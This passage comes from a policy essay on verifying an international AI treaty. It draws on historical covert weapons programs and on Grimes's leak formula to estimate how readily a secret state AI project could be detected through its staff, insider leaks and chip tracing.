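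The Soviet state could easily choose whom to trust, because the Communist Party already had to approve appointments to scientific posts, down to laboratory heads. The state classified the biological program more highly than the nuclear one, and probably only a few officers on the General Staff knew that it existed. Employees had to attend KGB briefings, where officers told them that the United States was secretly developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some scientists found this crude, but others may have believed it, which would have given them less reason to report their own side's cheating.

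Western governments had some warning of the Soviet biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists accepted this explanation.

Pasechnik exposed the program when he defected to Britain in 1989, during a business trip to France. Most accounts, including the University of Maryland (2013), date the defection to October, but Zilinskas gives March. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik revealed that the program was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. The two governments kept his information quiet, and the public did not learn his name until 1994, according to an earlier article by Zilinskas. In 1992, Alibek left for the United States, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program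 had broken the treaty.

As far as the public record shows, no insider before Vladimir Pasechnik had told the West how large the Soviet biological weapons program was. Few had the chance, because the Soviet Union let very few people with secrets travel. Pasechnik was able to defect because he was senior enough for the state to send him abroad. China's system for approving travel by AI staff has a similar weakness, since the people with the best reasons to travel may also be the ones who know most.

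Interviews also exposed part of an earlier Soviet program. After the German invasion of 1941, two German intelligence officers gathered information on biological weapons from prisoners of war, some of whom had worked at military facilities. The officers listed seven institutes around Moscow and Leningrad. Zilinskas writes that some of the information was wrong but much was worthwhile.

### Iraq's returning students

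Iraq began its secret enrichment work after Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) quotes an estimate that the nuclear program grew from 400 scientists to 7,000.

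*Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, also gives a figure of 7,000 scientists, along with 20,000 workers. Both men inspected Iraqi sites in 1991. They cite Kay's testimony to the US Senate, so the two estimates may have the same origin. The most important people probably numbered only a few hundred, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*.

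Many leaders of Iraq's nuclear weapons program had foreign degrees, according to exportcontrols.info's *Education and Training*. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who ran the program, took his doctorate in Britain and worked at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Two leaders of the centrifuge work had studied in Colorado and Wisconsin. Khidhir Hamza, who briefly headed the bomb's design, had degrees from MIT and Florida State. According to a summary of Hamza's memoir in the student newspaper Daily Bruin (2003), about half of Iraq's top 30 nuclear experts in 1990 had studied in the United States. Other Iraqis have accused Hamza of exaggerating, so that share is uncertain.

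Students whom Iraq sent abroad generally knew nothing about the weapons program, even when its Atomic Energy Commission paid their fees. They learned of it after coming home, when Jaffar had first pick of them, and few could refuse him. A professor in Wisconsin could therefore have named an Iraqi student to an investigator without knowing what the student would later do.

The program took a bigger risk when it sent working staff abroad. In late 1989, 22 members of the centrifuge team took a course in welding and pipework at Interatom, a German firm that also built enrichment equipment. One trainee slipped into a workshop and copied a piping layout, and a manager got the dimensions of a sensitive valve by pressing oily paper against it. An Interatom official complained to one of the group's leaders about his colleagues' sensitive questions. The firm canceled a second course when it discovered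 that the Baghdad company behind the contract was a front for the nuclear program.

Iraqi purchasing was usually more careful. According to exportcontrols.info, Anees Wadi, an Iraqi businessman living abroad, set up front companies across Europe that could pose as the final customers. In exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons*, Hamza explains that students, embassy employees and paid agents collected reports because ordering them through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) might have led to questions.

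Foreign governments missed the largest part of the program, which enriched uranium with calutrons. These machines use strong magnets to separate the two main kinds of uranium atom. The Manhattan Project had used them, and most experts thought no country would do so again. Iraq bought the magnets' iron cores from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, then finished them at home. Jaffar's staff developed the calutrons at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors regularly checked the reactors. A Yugoslav firm put up the buildings for a production plant at Tarmiya, and Iraq copied the plans to build a second plant farther north.

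The program came to light only after Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. In December 1990, Iraq released Western hostages it had held near nuclear sites. American analysts found particles on them that suggested calutrons, but the evidence was inconclusive. Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment. Planners realized that the site was important but did not know what it was for.

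A young electrical engineer who had trained abroad returned to Iraq in May 1990 to bring his family out, but the government forced him into its secret nuclear program. He defected a year later and described a huge project to enrich uranium with calutrons. In June 1991 UN inspectors photographed about 100 trucks carrying parts of the machines out of the back of a military compound, and Iraq soon admitted that it had been enriching uranium.

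In September the inspectors found the program's personnel records in Baghdad, across the street from hotels they had been using for months. Iraqi security forces held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days before both sides agreed to copy the documents. The inspectors got the staff list about nine years after the enrichment work began and well after they knew the program existed.

### Pakistan's engineer in Amsterdam

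Pakistan's best-known recruit, the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, learned his skills at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm. He had studied in West Berlin and taken a doctorate in Belgium, and he worked at FDO from May 1972 to December 1975, according to *A.Q. Khan*, a GlobalSecurity profile. FDO's parent was an important contractor to the Dutch partner in URENCO, the European consortium that enriched uranium with gas centrifuges, according to a book extract from Simon & Schuster. The Nuclear Museum says that Khan returned to Pakistan with stolen centrifuge designs and founded a laboratory at Kahuta in 1976.

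Khan also knew which European companies made the centrifuge parts. Pakistan already had nuclear scientists, 37 of whom had trained in the United States between 1955 and 1965, but they had no experience with modern centrifuges. Khan was the equivalent of a veteran AI researcher who could direct a team of capable newcomers. Reliable figures for Kahuta's early staff are scarce.

Khan's Dutch colleague Frits Veerman grew suspicious of him and warned his superiors, and the Dutch security service was watching Khan before he left. The authorities still let him go. Ruud Lubbers, who was the Dutch economics minister when Khan left, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it preferred to monitor him.

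The public learned of Pakistan's project through its purchases. In 1978 Frank Allaun, a British member of Parliament, asked the government about Pakistan's order for inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors, from the British branch of Emerson Electric. The United States cut off aid in April 1979, some three years after Khan founded his laboratory. Pakistan kept buying parts abroad, and German prosecutors later brought several cases over illegal exports. Pakistan tested its first bombs in 1998.

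### Libya's purchases from Khan

Libya became one of Khan's customers because it could not do the work itself. Libya began its weapons program in the early 1980s, according to an IAEA report described by the Los Angeles Times (2004). It turned down one offer from Khan, apparently because it thought the information was not worth the price, and made its main deals with him in 1995 (Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*). His network began supplying centrifuges and components in 1997 and a more advanced design in 2000, according to the Arms Control Association.

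Khan's network also offered training. The IAEA report mentions centrifuge-related training in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to the Taipei Times (2004). Even so, the Washington Institute writes that a lack of nuclear expertise severely limited what Libya could do at its main research center.

The amount Libya spent is unclear. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, cites a claim by Muammar Qaddafi's son that the whole program cost roughly $40 million. It also cites Western officials who thought Libya had paid Pakistani scientists as much as $100 million for technical help alone.

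According to *Case Study*, the Libyan chapter of a 2005 report by a US presidential commission, American analysts before 1999 thought Libya incapable of building nuclear weapons, partly because it had no trained group of sophisticated scientists. When they learned about Khan's shipments, they moved the earliest date for a Libyan bomb from 2015 to 2007. Inspectors later found the 2007 date unrealistic. The commission concluded that the analysts had mistaken buying parts for being able to use them. A verifier could make the same mistake about a state that had imported thousands of AI chips but had nobody to run them.

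A lack of scientists may not fully explain why Libya failed to build a nuclear weapon. In CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Braut-Hegghammer contrasts Libya, which failed badly, with Iraq, which came dangerously close. VCDNP, a research center in Vienna, summarizes her argument that neither leader made the bomb his top priority and that both had weakened the institutions needed to build one. But the two programs also differed in staffing. According to a review of her book on them in The New York Review of Books, Libya had money, while Iraq had both money and scientists.

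American and British intelligence discovered Libya's program through its supplier, Khan's network. By 2000 they had learned from inside the network that centrifuge equipment was going to Libya. In October 2003 Italy seized a shipment on the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, but another container of parts on board went unnoticed. Libya announced in December that it was giving up the program. According to the commission, American agencies also seem to have correctly identified the program's key people, which is easier in a country with few specialists.

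### People, purchases and sites

| Program | Staff | How long it stayed hidden | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Over 100,000, mostly Americans, with refugees among the leading scientists | About three years from the public, but never from the Soviets | Spies, and missing papers |
| Biopreparat | About 40,000, nearly all home-trained | Its scale, for about 18 years | A defector |
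| Iraq | An estimated 7,000 scientists, with many leaders trained abroad | About nine years | A defector, then inspectors after a lost war |
| Pakistan | No reliable count. Led by a returnee | About two years | Purchases |
| Libya | Few trained nationals, with foreign suppliers | Nearly 20 years | Spies in the supplier's network, and a seized ship |

Purchases exposed Pakistan and Libya because centrifuges need special parts that few companies make. Iraq's calutrons, by contrast, used materials and electronics that any research laboratory could buy. *Case Study* also notes that chemical and biological facilities have few recognizable features in satellite photographs. Foreign governments needed insiders to explain what they were seeing in Iraq and the Soviet Union. AI chips are easier to recognize than fermentation tanks, so a state that had to import thousands of them in secret would risk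 exposure through its purchases, as Pakistan did. A state that made its own chips, or could borrow them from its companies, would be harder to catch that way.

None of the five programs was discovered because someone noticed a particular scientist had disappeared, although Flerov came close. The people who talked ranged from Biopreparat's deputy director to an engineer who had been in Iraq's program for about a year. A foreign list of Iraqi nuclear scientists would probably have included Jaffar, but the engineer would have been much easier to miss.

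## How likely a secret staff is to be noticed

Any member of a covert program can expose it, so the risk of exposure grows with the number of people and with time. David Robert Grimes, then a physicist at Oxford, turned that idea into a formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to show that a faked moon landing would have needed too many people to stay secret. The same formula gives a rough estimate of the risk for a secret AI program.

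### The formula and its three cases

The formula starts with *p*, the chance that one person exposes the secret in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If *N* people know the secret and act independently, the chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one of them fails, which Grimes calls φ, is therefore:

φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Grimes treats φ as a rate that stays the same every year. The chance *L* that the secret has come out after *t* years is then:

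*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ)

To estimate *p*, Grimes used three American secrets that insiders exposed. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance program. Peter Buxtun revealed that the US Public Health Service had left men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis long after penicillin could cure it. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for *p*.

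| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly chance per person (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest of these rates for his main results. At that rate, φ is about 0.0006 a year for 150 people, so the chance of exposure over five years is 0.3 percent. The next table shows the same calculation for larger groups and for the FBI rate.

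| People who know | Chance of exposure in five years, lowest rate | Chance of exposure in five years, FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.3% | 17% |
| 356 | 0.7% | 34% |
| 5,000 | 9.6% | 97% |

David Luan thought that fewer than 150 people in the world could lead the training of a frontier model. DeepSeek's papers list 356 people, and MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have 5,000 technical staff. A covert program of 300 people, the middle estimate, would have a 0.6 percent chance of exposure at the lowest rate and a 30 percent chance at the FBI rate.

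International nuclear safeguards aim for a much higher chance of detection, about 90 percent for a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). For leaks alone to give a 90 percent chance of exposing the program within five years, each of the 300 people would need to have about a 1 in 500 chance of exposing it each year, more than eight times the FBI rate.

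### How far to trust the rates

The highest rate is 60 times the lowest, largely because of how Grimes counted the people who knew. For PRISM he used the agency's entire staff, though he acknowledges that far fewer probably knew about the program. If only 300 had known, the same method would give a rate 100 times higher. At that rate, a secret shared by 300 people would have a 44 percent chance of coming out within five years. Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts because they make conspirators look better at keeping secrets, which strengthens his case against the hoaxes. For a treaty verifier, the lowest rate is therefore a pessimistic estimate of how likely a secret is to leak.

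The choice of cases has the opposite effect, because all three secrets came out and nobody can count the ones that never did. Grimes concedes that this may make his rates too high, but thinks his high headcounts more than make up for it. The Soviet biological weapons program suggests that they may not always do so. Applying his method to Biopreparat's 40,000 employees and the 18 years before a defector revealed its scale gives a rate of about one in a million, a quarter of his lowest. The Soviet state vetted its scientists and rarely let them travel, whereas the American whistleblowers lived in a country with a free press.

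Project Raven, the Emirati hacking unit, suggests a much higher rate of leaks. About 15 Americans stayed after their authorization ended, and the project was in the news within about three years. Even at the FBI rate, the formula gives a group that size only about a 1 percent chance of exposure in three years. One leak can't establish a rate, and other people also worked on the project. But foreign staff with doubts about their employer may be far more likely to talk than the average government employee. Grimes notes that *p* will vary with how committed people are to the secret.

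The formula also assumes that a single leak exposes everything, but someone has to hear the report and believe it. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years before the scandal broke. A verifier who received an anonymous message about a secret model would have to distinguish it from rumors and deliberate falsehoods, so a leak is more likely than a finding that governments would act on.

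Staff turnover adds to the number of people who know. The original formula holds only when that number stays constant, so *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced it with one that adds up the risk as the number changes. If a program of 300 replaced 30 people a year and those who left still knew the secret, its five-year chance of exposure at the FBI rate would rise from 30 to about 36 percent. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) also gives the corrected formula but reuses the lowest rate, so its estimate still depends on the cases used in 2016.

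For a treaty, the model's most serious omission is foreign intelligence. The model covers only leaks by insiders and leaves out anything that outsiders discover, such as an intercepted message or a suspicious building. It counts defectors, but none of the three cases involved a foreign government trying to recruit the staff. A covert AI program would face several such governments at once. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer now at RAND, argues that human sources will still matter as AI changes intelligence work.

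A foreign government can also learn of a program by recruiting its staff, without the program becoming public. By Grimes's standard the Manhattan Project stayed secret until 1945, but a verifier would count it as exposed almost at once, because Soviet intelligence knew about it. The figures of 0.6 and 30 percent are therefore better read as the chance that a program of 300 becomes public through its own staff. The chance that at least one foreign government learns of it is higher, but nobody has the data to say by how much.

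### Noticing that people have gone

An observer may spot a program without any leak if well-known researchers stop publishing or leave their companies at about the same time. The observer needs a list of researchers and a record of their usual activity, such as where they work and how often they publish. Twenty absences among people with the same rare skill need an explanation, though a single absence means little.

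Georgy Flerov inferred the existence of the Western atomic bomb project in 1942 from papers missing from the journals. The International Atomic Energy Agency systematically reads published science for its safeguards, and Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes doing the same for AI, mainly to catch people who publish forbidden work. Looking for people who have stopped publishing would use the same records but require a more complete list.

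This example uses some invented numbers. About 1,800 people contribute to models at China's ten leading labs, by the rough estimate used earlier. DeepSeek marked ten of its V4 contributors as having left, about one in 30 of its research and engineering staff. If the ten labs together lost one in 30 of their contributors every year, 60 people would leave. Suppose an observer could soon find four out of five of them at another company, a university or a start-up, leaving 12 unaccounted for in an ordinary year. A covert program that took 30 veterans from these labs in one year would raise that to 42. Chance alone might move the total by three or four, so 42 would stand out.

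The signal would be weaker if the observer could trace only half of those who left. Then 30 people would be missing in an ordinary year and 60 in the year the program started. An ordinary event could also cause an increase that large. When Baichuan gave up building frontier models, for example, its engineers had good reason to leave or change fields. An unannounced start-up could also hire 30 people. The observer would have grounds to ask where the missing people were, but not to accuse the state of cheating.

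Publication records are less useful for spotting a secret staff now that the leading American labs don't publish much of their best work. If a researcher has published nothing since joining one of these labs, leaving for a secret program won't create a noticeable gap. Even in a field where everyone publishes, many people go a year between papers, so a gap might take two years to recognize, and by then a covert program could have finished its model. Changes of employer show up faster, as they did at DeepSeek.

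A treaty would itself make missing staff harder to notice, because many others would be changing jobs. Scher guesses that if frontier research became illegal, total effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If staff numbers fell in proportion, at least 4,500 people would have to find other work, based on MIRI's figure of 5,000 technical staff. Thirty missing veterans would be fewer than one in 100 of that group. To notice their absence, the verifier would have to start the list before the treaty took effect and keep following people afterward.

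The method can reveal only people the observer already knows of. It would miss graduates who had never published, so the observer would have to notice the veterans. A state with enough experienced engineers unknown abroad would not need to recruit anyone on the list.

### What verification researchers propose

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check compliance, eight of them aimed at covert projects. Scher ranks them by an informal judgment of cost and benefit. Whistleblowers come first, followed by gathering intelligence on known targets, gathering intelligence to find unknown ones, and interviews. International search warrants, public statements by leaders, lie detection and sting operations rank lower.

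Two of the proposals would make staff more willing to report. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A verifier would need another source of money, since a state caught cheating might pay no fine. Scher also suggests extending asylum to a whistleblower's family. This would matter most to people in countries with exit controls, provided the family could get out.

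The other proposal is for leaders to declare publicly that joining a secret frontier project is a serious offense, even under orders. In 1973 CIA Director James Schlesinger ordered all his employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A government running a covert program could make the declaration insincerely, but its staff would then know that their own leaders had called the work a crime, and might find it harder to believe the project was legitimate.

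Finding unknown researchers is harder. Scher suggests that intelligence agencies first identify people and organizations likely to do forbidden research, then investigate them with human sources and intercepted communications, as they have done with secret weapons programs. He thinks the field is small enough that monitoring it is conceivable. But an agency can't identify a recent graduate as a likely recruit unless it knows that the graduate exists. The paper offers no method for finding such graduates, and Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs because only the chips and data centers leave much physical trace.

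Interviews have a similar limit. Suppose a verifier could interview 100 people a year, chosen at random from the 1,800 contributors, and 30 of the 1,800 were secretly working on the program. Over five years, the verifier would speak to about eight of the 30. If each had a 10 percent chance of revealing something, the chance of catching at least one would be 57 percent. If each had a 1 percent chance, it would be 8 percent. The 10 percent and 1 percent figures are assumptions, and Scher notes that scientists have not established polygraphs as reliable screening tools, although the CIA and NSA require them for all personnel. If none of the program's staff were among the 1,800, the interviews would not find any of them.

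A search warrant could specify a place without naming any of the staff. Scher reasons that researchers usually keep records of their ideas and experiments, so inspectors who reached the right office would probably find evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any site in a member state at short notice, and the state cannot legally refuse. No member has yet requested such an inspection. Inspectors would still need a reason to choose a particular building.

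*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for verifying AI agreements. Only two would monitor where researchers work, and Scher helped write both. Five include protection for whistleblowers, and four include human intelligence or interviews.

Scher and his colleagues think the people-based methods are ready to use. They say whistleblower programs, interviews and ordinary intelligence gathering would be straightforward to set up, and they expect whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. But they are uncertain how easy verification would be overall. In another paper, Scher and Thiergart were also hopeful about whistleblowers and interviews, but they assumed that governments would be strongly committed to making an agreement work. Neither paper estimates the chance of detecting a program of a given size.

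### Chips as a second clue

Scher argues that if AI systems can do most AI research before a treaty begins, a covert project will need little besides computing power. The chips would then be a better clue than the staff. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that hiding computing power equal to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be difficult, though they can't rule it out. If a state doesn't try to hide its sites, satellites and other methods should find most of those with the computing power of at least about 10,000 H100s, partly because of their cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, so a strict limit on training could cover sites that satellites would miss.

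Sales records can help when satellite searches fail. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect they could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 according to Axios' *First look* (2026), is more optimistic. It estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. That would still leave about 300,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart also prefer following chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips and scattered sites can increasingly work together on one model.

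The two clues are more useful together. If insiders had a 30 percent chance of exposing a program, a search for its chips had a 50 percent chance of finding them, and the two were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 65 percent. In practice, each could help the other. An intelligence agency that found an unexplained data center could try to identify the people who worked there, including those who had never published anything, and a nervous engineer could tell inspectors which building to visit.
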